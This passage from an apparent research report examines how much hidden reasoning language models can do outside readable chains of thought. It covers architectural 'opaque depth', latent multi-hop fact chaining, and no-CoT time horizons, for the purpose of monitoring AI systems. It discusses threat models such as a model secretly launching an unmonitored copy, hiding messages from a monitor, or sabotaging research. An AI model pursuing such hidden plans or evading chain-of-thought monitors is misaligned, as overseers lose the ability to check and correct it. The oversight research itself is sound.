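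Most of the depth comes from long sums, because adding k numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds. Each layer has three sums over d numbers and one over the 4d numbers inside the multi-layer perceptron, which together take about 4 log₂ d + 2 rounds. An attention head adds about 128 products to compare two tokens (7 rounds), then combines information from all S positions (log₂ S rounds). Everything else takes about 8 steps, so the total depth per layer is about 4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17.

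Take a model with 80 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 = 2¹³ and 131,072 = 2¹⁷, its depth is

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880.

Doubling the length of the text adds only one step per layer, which brings the total to 6,960. Doubling the hidden size adds 320 steps. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

A chain of thought does not increase opaque depth. If this model writes 1,000 tokens, its whole computation can be up to 6,880,000 steps long, but it still produces a readable token at least every 6,880 steps. If all four modules of the bus scaffold ran on this model and exchanged only text, the scaffold's opaque depth would also be 6,880.

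Depth figures depend on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 by hand, and their automatic calculator gave 5,728. Redwood Research got 1,954 by merging neighbouring operations into single gates and letting others run in parallel. The approximate formula gives 1,976. A figure therefore means little unless it is compared with another from the same method. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

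### Looped transformers

Raschka describes one looped transformer, Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. The activations pass through all 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers with only 22 sets of weights. This saves memory for the weights but takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

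Other models loop more. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. A 2025 research model has two layers at the start, two at the end and four in between that can repeat as often as the user chooses. With 64 repeats, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 layers. More repeats helped it with mathematics and programming, but the gains on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight. In separate experiments that Raschka describes, looping improved multi-step reasoning without increasing how much a model could memorise.

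If the 80-layer model ran its whole stack twice, its opaque depth would double to 13,760. An ordinary 160-layer model would have the same depth, so looping doesn't in itself create a new kind of hidden reasoning. It does make it easier for a developer, or even a user, to add depth.

To save memory, developers can let several passes share the store of earlier activations that attention reads from. According to Redwood Research, some forms of sharing let early layers read what later passes computed for earlier tokens. Hidden steps can then continue from token to token, and the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing between their two passes, but the model performed worse, so they released the version without sharing.

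### Continuous thoughts and full-bandwidth transformers

COCONUT, a method from Meta, removes the token bottleneck by feeding the model's final activations straight back into the first layer as a "continuous thought". The model can repeat this many times before it writes any text. Each thought adds a whole forward pass to the hidden chain, so 1,000 of them would give the 80-layer model an opaque depth of 6,880,000. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens instead, the computation would be equally long, but a person could read the intermediate steps.

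A full-bandwidth transformer keeps the text and adds a hidden channel beside it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the model's final activations from the step before:

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

Here h stands for the previous activations and e for the new token, both as lists of numbers. W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, so the token controls how much of each hidden number gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

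The total number of steps the model can take while writing doesn't change, but intermediate results can now return to the bottom of the stack without becoming words. The opaque depth is therefore the depth of one forward pass times the number of tokens written. A reader would see a normal-looking chain of thought and might not realise that a second chain was running alongside it.

Wang and colleagues found that their billion-parameter models did about as well as standard models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. Some also wrote shorter reasoning, but Raschka notes that this effect disappeared after the models learned to follow instructions.

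These models may use much less hidden depth than they have. Feeding activations back one token at a time makes training slow, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with two or three passes over the whole text, processing all the tokens in parallel on each pass. The activations barely changed after the third pass, even when they ran 30. If three passes closely approximate the full recurrence, the model isn't relying on hidden chains thousands of passes long, at least on ordinary text. Larger models whose training rewards long hidden chains might behave differently.

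### State-space and diffusion models

State-space models, such as Mamba, carry a summary from each token to the next. The updates to this summary are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the cup instructions, so a long chain of them can be computed in far fewer sequential steps than there are tokens. Redwood Research therefore gives Mamba only a moderately higher depth than a comparable transformer. The updates in a true recurrent network can't be combined this way, so its depth grows with the length of the text.

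A text diffusion model writes a rough draft of a whole passage and revises it repeatedly. If only the text passes from one draft to the next, as in LLaDA and Dream, the opaque depth is the depth of one revision. If activations also pass between drafts, as in Google's DiffusionGemma, the opaque depth is the sum of the depths of all the revisions.

A person may be able to read a model's drafts and still learn little about its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes 8 as its answer in the first draft and 7 in the next. A person can see that the answer changed but not why.

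The table compares the designs, assuming that one pass always has a depth of 6,880.

| Design | What passes on without becoming text | Opaque depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing from the upper layers to the lower ones | 6,880 |
| Looped, two passes | Activations, within one token | 13,760 |
| State-space | A summary, from token to token | Moderately above 6,880 |
| Diffusion, text only | Nothing between drafts | 6,880 |
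| Diffusion with activations, 50 drafts | Activations, from draft to draft | 344,000 |
| COCONUT, 1,000 thoughts | Final activations, in place of tokens | 6,880,000 |
| Full-bandwidth, 1,000 tokens | Final activations, alongside tokens | 6,880,000 |

### How deep current models are

Redwood Research found no open model that uses a chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That includes GPT-6 Astra, although people disagree about whether looping explains its results.

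Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models wider. Among open models it rises roughly as the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) to the power ¼. Scaling laws suggest that this number should grow as the square root of training compute, so depth would grow as compute to the power ⅛. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of

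5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

a year and doubles every three to four years. Running a model's layers twice would bring the same increase at once.

This trend is slightly slower than the one Roger assumed. Between a model of Chinchilla's size and Roger's upper limit, his exponent of 0.3 gives about 25 times the depth, while the 0.26 that Redwood Research measured gives about 16 times. So the forecast that ordinary scaling adds little depth has held up so far, but it doesn't cover a change in model design.

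Mixture-of-experts models may be shallower than others of similar size. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, side by side and use only a few for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gave one such design, with 11 billion active parameters, a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But that design had only 28 layers, against Gemma's 48, and its depth was calculated for a much shorter text, so the experts may account for little of the difference.

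### Where the measure goes wrong

Redwood Research admits that its measure is misleading for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model. Each of the model's 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 steps each, which adds about 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing dangerous reasoning. Kimi-K3, another open model, is harder to judge. Its high depth comes from a relative of the state-space design. Redwood Research considers this depth somewhat worrying, but probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers. A better measure might give less weight to paths that involve very little computation.

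The measure also counts every token as readable, even if training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish or a private code. Redwood Research chose this deliberately, because developers can calculate depth before they train a model but can't know in advance how legible its reasoning will be. Requiring clear English might also tempt developers to train for text that only looks clear. Low depth therefore supports premise 2 of the argument for scaffolds, that no single call can do the dangerous reasoning alone, but not premise 3, that the words mean what they appear to mean.

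Measuring depth alone also misses how much hidden work large groups of models can do. Agents that exchanged activations instead of text could do far more hidden work in total than a single recurrent model, without much more depth. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation that connected models can do without any of it passing through text.

Even for a single model, low depth only helps if the dangerous task needs a long chain of steps. Redwood Research thinks this is true of plans such as secretly setting up an unmonitored copy of a model inside a company, but accepts that models can do some harm without much hidden reasoning. A low-depth model might also use methods it never worked out in readable text, such as a way of hiding messages in its chain of thought. It may have learned them by imitating a deeper model, which could have worked them out in its activations.

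Finally, depth is an upper bound, not a measure of ability. Finding the shallowest circuit is too hard, so researchers calculate the depth of one that works, and the true value may be lower. A model with random weights has the same calculated depth as a trained one. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning inside one forward pass, much as Christiano proposed. The model then does more reasoning without writing it down, but its opaque depth stays the same.

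## Chaining facts without writing the steps

Researchers test how much hidden reasoning models do by asking them questions that depend on several facts in a row and require an immediate answer. "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is a two-hop question. The first hop goes from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which the question doesn't name but the model must identify before it can make the second hop.

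An n-hop question has n of these steps and n − 1 bridge entities. If each relation r is a function that takes one entity to another, the answer is rₙ(…r₂(r₁(e))), where e is the entity named in the question.

### Right answers without any chaining

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both hops. Many web pages mention both the song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, who was married to its performer, John Lennon. A model trained on those pages can learn a co-occurrence shortcut that goes straight from the song to Ono. A model can also guess. If the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain actor was born, "United States" will be right fairly often, whoever the actor is. A model that replies "1984, United States" has written down the bridge entity, so its answer isn't evidence of hidden reasoning.

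The subject of a question and its answer often appear together in training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) examines an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities. For 85% of them, at least one document in a public collection of training text mentions both the celebrity and the answer.

Some researchers therefore remove suspect questions, and others invent facts that no model can have seen. Researchers can also ignore the answers and look for the bridge entity in the model's activations.

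### Finding the bridge entity inside the model

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, on 45,595 two-hop prompts. For example, Yang and colleagues took the activations at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted them into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped at that layer. They used the log probability of "Stevie" as a recall score and compared it with the score after a phrase about a different singer, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, the right song gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, against 50% by chance.

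For the second hop, they changed the activations x slightly, in the direction that raises the recall score R fastest:

x′ = x + α∇R(x),

where α is the size of the change. If the model uses the singer to find the mother, this should bring its answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again against 50% by chance.

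Larger models were better at working out who the singer was, but no better at using the result. Yang and colleagues thought this might reflect a basic limit of the architecture or of how developers train it. Results varied widely around these averages, though, and for some of the 52 types of question the evidence for both hops was strong.

These tests can show that a two-hop route exists, but not that the model's answer depends on it. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues tested that dependence by swapping the bridge entity, Texas, for California, and the model's answer changed.

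### Second hops that start too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated which layers handle each hop. They started with 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and filtered them separately for each of six open models. They dropped this question if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", because it was probably guessing a famous name. They also dropped it if the model gave that answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", which suggests a direct link from the song to Ono.

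To find the bridge entity, they copied the activations at the word "Imagine" into a separate prompt that listed things, such as Syria and Samsung, with a description of each. If the model then described John Lennon, the activations must have encoded him. This worked in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the original question correctly. When one 40-layer model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the final answer around layer 17.

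The timing of the first hop seemed to matter. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared around layer 9 in questions the model got right and around layer 12 in questions it got wrong, even though it knew both facts. Biran and colleagues suggest that when the bridge entity appears late, the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop, though earlier layers may.

They tested this by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the cases the models had got wrong. They counted a case as fixed if any combination of layers worked, so a practical method, which would have to pick the layers in advance, would recover fewer. But the result suggests that many failures came from the order of the layers and not from missing knowledge. A looped transformer similarly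 passes the output of later layers back through earlier ones, and does so on every question.

### Why the type of bridge entity matters

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduces SOCRATES, the most thoroughly filtered dataset of real facts, with 7,232 questions. Its developers removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the companies' mostly secret training data. They also removed questions that a model could answer with the key information missing, and answers in which it had written out its reasoning. The score is the share of the remaining questions that the model gets right, counting only those where it knows both facts separately.

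GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it had to answer immediately and 92.8% when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, the best of the 41 models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.4%. On a similar mix of questions without the filters, the models scored about three times as high on average, so shortcuts had probably inflated earlier results.

Accuracy varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where someone was born, GPT-4o scored 84.5%. When it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in someone's birth year, GPT-4o scored 5.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed nearly the same gap. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 use a year and only 166 use a country, so the low overall scores mostly reflect how well models handle years. With a much larger share of country questions, the same models would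 have appeared to be good at hidden reasoning.

The researchers suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, they also found the bridge entity in the activations more often when it was a country. If they are right, a model chains two facts more readily when the facts are familiar, even if it has never seen the particular starting point and answer together.

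Only one test could completely rule out co-occurrence. It used OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data, so the researchers could check that no training text contained both a question's starting entity and its answer. They found 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 correctly at some point, and in 12 of those it had learned the separate facts first. Even this small model could occasionally chain facts.

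### Facts that a model learns separately

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided shortcuts by making up the facts. In one of their 693 chains, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four existing models, including GPT-4o, on the made-up facts. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts.

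On those 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could check, the right city was no more probable than a random one, so the models hadn't made even partial progress.

The models did much better if both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. But the same-document case may not involve chaining. If the model sees "Russ" and then "Showing" in one document, it can learn to connect them directly. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can use attention to pick them up instead of retrieving them from memory.

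The first version of the paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to chain facts without writing the steps, and described this as potentially good news for safety. Agents with this limitation might have to plan in text that people can read. It might also be harder for a model to pursue hidden goals.

A later version softened this conclusion after an experiment that paired an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. It can't have learned these answers from earlier text, because the people didn't exist. The later version calls language models "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning. It also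 warns that artificial experiments can make models look incapable, and that shortcuts can have the opposite effect.

### Why newly learned facts are hard to use

The later version also suggests an explanation for the original failure. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", but for the second hop the model has to start from Hay and look up another fact. The model may represent Hay differently in these two roles.

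*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found evidence of such a mismatch. Shi taught three small open models changes to facts they already knew, such as a person's new citizenship, then asked about a consequence, such as the new country's head of state. After ordinary training, the models answered 30% of 213 such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts. The models named the new country when asked directly, but their middle-layer activations still mostly resembled those for the old one.

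Shi then replaced the activations at the bridge entity with those the model produces when it reads the new country's name. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised one model's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. The replacement had to happen before the late layers, as expected from Biran's results.

Training can bring about the same change permanently. Shi added a term to the training objective,

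L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h stands for the activations at a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of", and e for those at the country's name in a neutral sentence. The smaller L is, the more the model treats the description as if it were the name. (A further term keeps other people's countries where they were.) The models then answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, more than they had with their original knowledge, although the training included no multi-hop questions.

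Other researchers have reached similar results with different methods. In the experiments in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), lower layers built the bridge entity correctly, but upper layers had mainly learned to output it instead of reasoning from it. Training the model in a recurrent style, so that it could reuse the same circuits, helped considerably. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a simpler remedy for small artificial tasks, which is to add examples that map each bridge entity to itself.

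*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* offers evidence that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it can write out its reasoning. This may be because the model needs one copy in the lower layers for first hops and another in the higher layers for second hops. Hidden chaining would then use up some of the model's capacity, and a model might learn to do it only for facts it often needs to combine.

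The two-hop curse therefore gives an overseer little protection. It affects facts that a model learned in a particular way, and Shi's method largely removes it without changing the model's architecture.

### What each extra hop costs

Many models may be able to chain two facts, but longer chains could still be much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on facts about an invented world, such as that Jennifer's instructor is Robert. They showed each model every individual fact and a random selection of multi-hop questions with answers, then tested it on questions they had held back.

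The table shows roughly how many training questions the models needed to get more than 80% of the test questions right. The two-hop figures are the smallest amounts the researchers tried.

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The improvement was sudden. In the larger world, the model was 6% accurate when trained on a million four-hop questions and 100% accurate when trained on two million. A test that finds no four-hop ability may therefore give little warning that a model is close to acquiring it.

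The model needed so much training data mainly because of the number of possible relation sequences. With 20 relations to choose from, each extra hop multiplies that number by 20. When Yao and colleagues kept the first two relations the same in every question, 20,000 four-hop questions were enough to train the model.

Models also needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million when they trained on two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop. Early training built the circuits for the first hops, and later training added to them. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less.

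Inside a trained four-hop model, the hops followed the order of the layers. Changing the first bridge entity affected the answer mostly in the first layer, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers two and three. Later ones came higher up. Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L needed for k hops satisfies

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits in each activation, d the hidden size and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that where the model directs its attention doesn't depend on the person named in the question.

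So the minimum number of layers grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the bound is far too loose to predict what a real model can do. The smallest GPT-2, the design they used, has a hidden size of 768 and 12 attention heads per layer. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would require a second layer only for chains longer than about 1.2 million hops. The layers a model uses in practice depend on the circuits it learns.

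Yao and colleagues found the same need for large amounts of training data in pretrained models and in models with up to 770 million parameters. Today's leading models are much larger and are trained on far more text, so these figures can't predict how many hops they will manage.

### How far newer models get

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a harder test based on real facts. Each question starts with a fact that is a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died, and the number is then needed to find another fact. A three-hop question might ask for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium.

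Greenblatt chose facts with little connection to each other, so that models were unlikely to have learned the answer directly. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so the questions were sound.

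| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model Greenblatt tried was at or near chance. Newer models weren't always better: Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The Claude and Gemini results in the table come from prompts with filler after the question, namely the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Filler adds no layers, so a lack of depth can't have been the model's only limitation. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because Google doesn't let users switch the model's reasoning off. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the answer for the model and marking any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have gone unreported, but Greenblatt thought it less than 10% likely that this had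 significantly inflated the scores.

A related experiment separates chaining facts from recalling several at once. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, which it could look up in parallel. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Opus 4.5 fell from 86% to 7%. Models can match elements to their atomic numbers almost perfectly, so most of the difficulty must come from using a result they have just worked out.

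Chaining facts was much easier when the model didn't have to retrieve them from memory. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it might need and repeated the question and tables several times. It then answered every two- and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

### The same question with more hops

By September 2026 the limit had moved. GPT-6 Astra had done surprisingly well on mathematics problems without written reasoning, and Rohan Subramani suspected the problems were in its training data. To check, Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and gave each at least 20 times to Astra and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani instructed the models to answer on the first token, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 runs per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

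Four of the prompts are versions of one question. To answer the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it, so the model has to identify the city first.

| Starting point | What the model has to work out first | Steps in total | Astra | Sol |
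|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Nothing | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | The national capital furthest downstream | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a German city | Its longest river, then the capital | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | The city of his birth, then the river and the capital | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell from 100% to 20% across the four versions, which suggests that it was following the chain at least most of the time. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model might guess the inventor from that detail alone, without using the geography. If Astra had done that, its accuracy would have been about the same for all four versions.

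Some hops were harder than others. The Danube and Ulm versions differ by only four correct answers in 50 runs, which could easily be chance. Ulm's link to the Danube may also be so familiar that it hardly counts as a hop. Replacing "Ulm" with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" lowered Astra's accuracy by 42 percentage points, even though that fact is well known. So the length of the chain may matter as well as the obscurity of the facts. In another pair of prompts, Astra stayed at 100% after Subramani replaced sake with a description of Japan's flag and national drink.

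Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can handle questions with four or five hops, at least one of them through a fairly rare fact, while Sol manages two or three. The test was informal, and running one question fifty times measures how reliably a model answers that question, not five-hop questions in general. Astra also failed completely at a short code-breaking puzzle, and at some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer within two minutes. Still, the gap between the two models is too large and consistent to attribute to chance, and Subramani no longer strongly suspected that Astra had memorised the answers.

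The cause of the improvement is less clear. OpenAI attributes it to the model's greater intelligence, not to recurrence or training against the chain of thought. Subramani did not think this explained it, because something inside the model must allow it to look up more facts in a row. Subramani considers Astra a looped transformer and thinks looping may help more than its modest effect on depth suggests. A second pass gives the model another chance to use facts stored in its early layers, and it can carry back far more information than a single token would. Biran's back-patching experiments make this plausible, since they corrected many wrong answers in this way. But nobody outside OpenAI has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops.

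### From trivia questions to harmful plans

The best models can reach several conclusions in a row without writing them down. This leaves little support for the hope that models would have to plan in readable text because they can't combine two facts silently. An overseer therefore can't assume that a module's first sentence reflects only one step of thought.

Answering a five-hop question requires much less than making a five-step plan, because the question gives the steps and the model only has to follow them. A planner has to choose each step, compare it with alternatives and notice what could go wrong. In Yao's experiments, long chains took a lot of training to learn because there were many possible sequences of steps, even though each question specified which one to follow. Planning adds the problem of finding a good sequence among them.

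In other respects, these questions are harder than a harmful module's task would be, because they combine facts chosen to be unrelated. To favour one manufacturer, the planner in the bus scaffold would need facts about prices, suppliers and councils. Those facts would be closely related, and many would already be in its prompt. GPT-4o's results with countries and Opus 4.5's with tables suggest that models chain such facts much more easily.

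A reader of Greenblatt's results asked whether a model trying to sabotage AI research would need to combine facts it had never seen together. Greenblatt replied that the relevant information might not be in the prompt at the best moment for sabotage, but would be much more closely associated than the facts in the test. Greenblatt thought poor performance on hop questions might indicate a broader weakness within a single forward pass, but said it wasn't clear how the number of hops a model can do relates to its ability to scheme.

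Nobody has measured how many hops any particular harmful act requires, so the available figures are guesses. Balesni and colleagues came to think that researchers should stop using trivia as a stand-in for such acts. They recommended giving agents realistic harmful tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning, to test whether the agents can complete the tasks without revealing what they are doing.

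## How long a task a model can do with no written reasoning

Researchers can measure a task by how long it would take a person, instead of by counting hops. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, built such a measure for agents that can reason in writing and use tools. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines an agent's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Speeding up a certain Python program, for example, takes a specialist about eight hours. A no-CoT time horizon applies the same measure to a model that has to answer immediately.

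### From human times to a 50% point

Researchers first need a set of questions and the time each one takes a person. Greenblatt, who also wrote the hop questions about atomic numbers and US states, collected 907 mostly easy math competition problems. The times are Claude Opus 4.5's estimates, not measurements, of how long each problem would take the median student who qualifies for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students.

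Greenblatt left out several better-known problem collections because Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of the problems right without written reasoning, and did as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so this pattern suggests contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data and the model had memorised them.

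The next step is to make the model answer immediately and record which answers are right. Researchers then correct the scores for guessing, so that 25% on questions with four options counts as zero, and fit a falling curve to the results. The usual curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the fraction t/h is 1, so p is one half, and h is the time horizon. With h = 20 minutes and s = 0.55, for example, the model succeeds on 78% of two-minute tasks and 22% of tasks that take 200 minutes.

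Researchers estimate how much h depends on the particular questions by drawing thousands of random samples from their data and fitting a curve to each. They report the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting values of h.

Opus 4.5 solved about 50% of problems that take an AIME qualifier three to four minutes when the prompt repeated each problem five times. Repetition helps for reasons explained below.

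### What the number does not mean

A model with a half-hour horizon produces its answer in one forward pass, or a few if the answer is longer than one token, so the half hour is not the time the model takes.

A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for shorter tasks. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with written reasoning allowed, it measured a horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80% (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 …*). An overseer who worries about a single successful act of sabotage should also look at tasks longer than the 50% horizon, because the model still completes some of them.

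The time horizon depends on whose solving times define task length. A professional mathematician would solve the same problems faster than an AIME qualifier, so using the mathematician's times would give a model a shorter horizon for the same correct answers.

Tasks also take people a long time for different reasons. Someone checking an agent's log for signs of sabotage may spend most of an hour reading. A transformer processes the whole log in parallel, so it may need very little step-by-step thought to do the same task. Someone solving a logic puzzle spends nearly all their time on steps that depend on one another.

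### Half an hour of competition mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics around the time of its release in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives a no-CoT time horizon of 30.9 minutes in that test, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is 8.6 times as long, or slightly more than three doublings. The no-CoT horizon had been doubling about once a year, according to Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, so one release added roughly three years of progress at the earlier rate.

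The institute warned that contamination might have inflated the figure, and that it had little time for testing. It didn't test whether Astra could use this ability to evade a monitor.

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its reasoning into the answer or into the commands it sends to other software. OpenAI considers this a problem for oversight, because a monitor with no chain of thought to read can check only the model's actions. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning, so outside researchers have had to tell the model to answer at once and then check that OpenAI's system reports no reasoning tokens.

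### Thirty-seven benchmarks and ten imaginary ones

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, covers many more kinds of task, including science exams, programming, chess and spotting sabotage. It uses 37 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) from *Think Fast*, an earlier paper on the subject by the same researchers. The answers are a single token in 31 of the benchmarks and longer in the other six. The researchers told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and had to give the answer as its first token.

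GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes on the short-answer benchmarks. For Astra, the same method gave 2.5 hours, or 4.1 hours with the six other benchmarks included. The researchers did not believe either figure. Astra had scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had few long tasks, so the data barely showed where its success rate starts to fall. The fitted curve was nearly flat (s = 0.276). If the curve were right, Astra could answer without written reasoning about a third of questions that take a person 32 hours.

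To bring the curve down, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would get every question on them wrong.

| Benchmarks in the fit | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task |
| 31 short-answer and 10 hypothetical | 18.7 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| All 37 | 4.1 hours | 35 minutes to 1,157 hours |
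| All 37 and 10 hypothetical | 25.4 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |

They also estimated the horizon without the benchmarks that Astra had mastered and got 9.2 minutes. This is probably too low, because it excludes Astra's best results. Overall, they judged that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. In *Think Fast*, they had expected horizons to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

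One reader objected that the imaginary zeros determine the result. The fitted curve doesn't predict them, so the reader asked what other evidence supports them. Going by the data alone, the reader would not have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The reader preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer. If it had one, the reader thought it would probably be "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

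The researchers replied that the curve gives no useful information when a model gets nearly everything right. Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so a fuller suite would surely have included long tasks that it can't do at all. Adding even one hypothetical benchmark of such tasks, each 32 hours long, lowers the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6 hours. The researchers tried adding different numbers of benchmarks with different task lengths, and the median stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. They conceded that the method was "not super principled".

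The reader's doubt applies mainly to the shorter imaginary tasks, since it is hard to believe that any current model could do 32 hours of human work in one forward pass. If only tasks of 32 hours or more count as certain failures, the median is an hour with three such benchmarks and 36 minutes with ten, both a little longer than the headline figure. The number of imaginary benchmarks is still arbitrary, and changing it wouldn't resolve the objection that a single curve doesn't fit Astra's results.

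The results on separate benchmarks support that complaint. Sixteen benchmarks gave usable horizons, ranging from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, and eight of those were under three minutes. The table shows some examples, using the median over the random samples.

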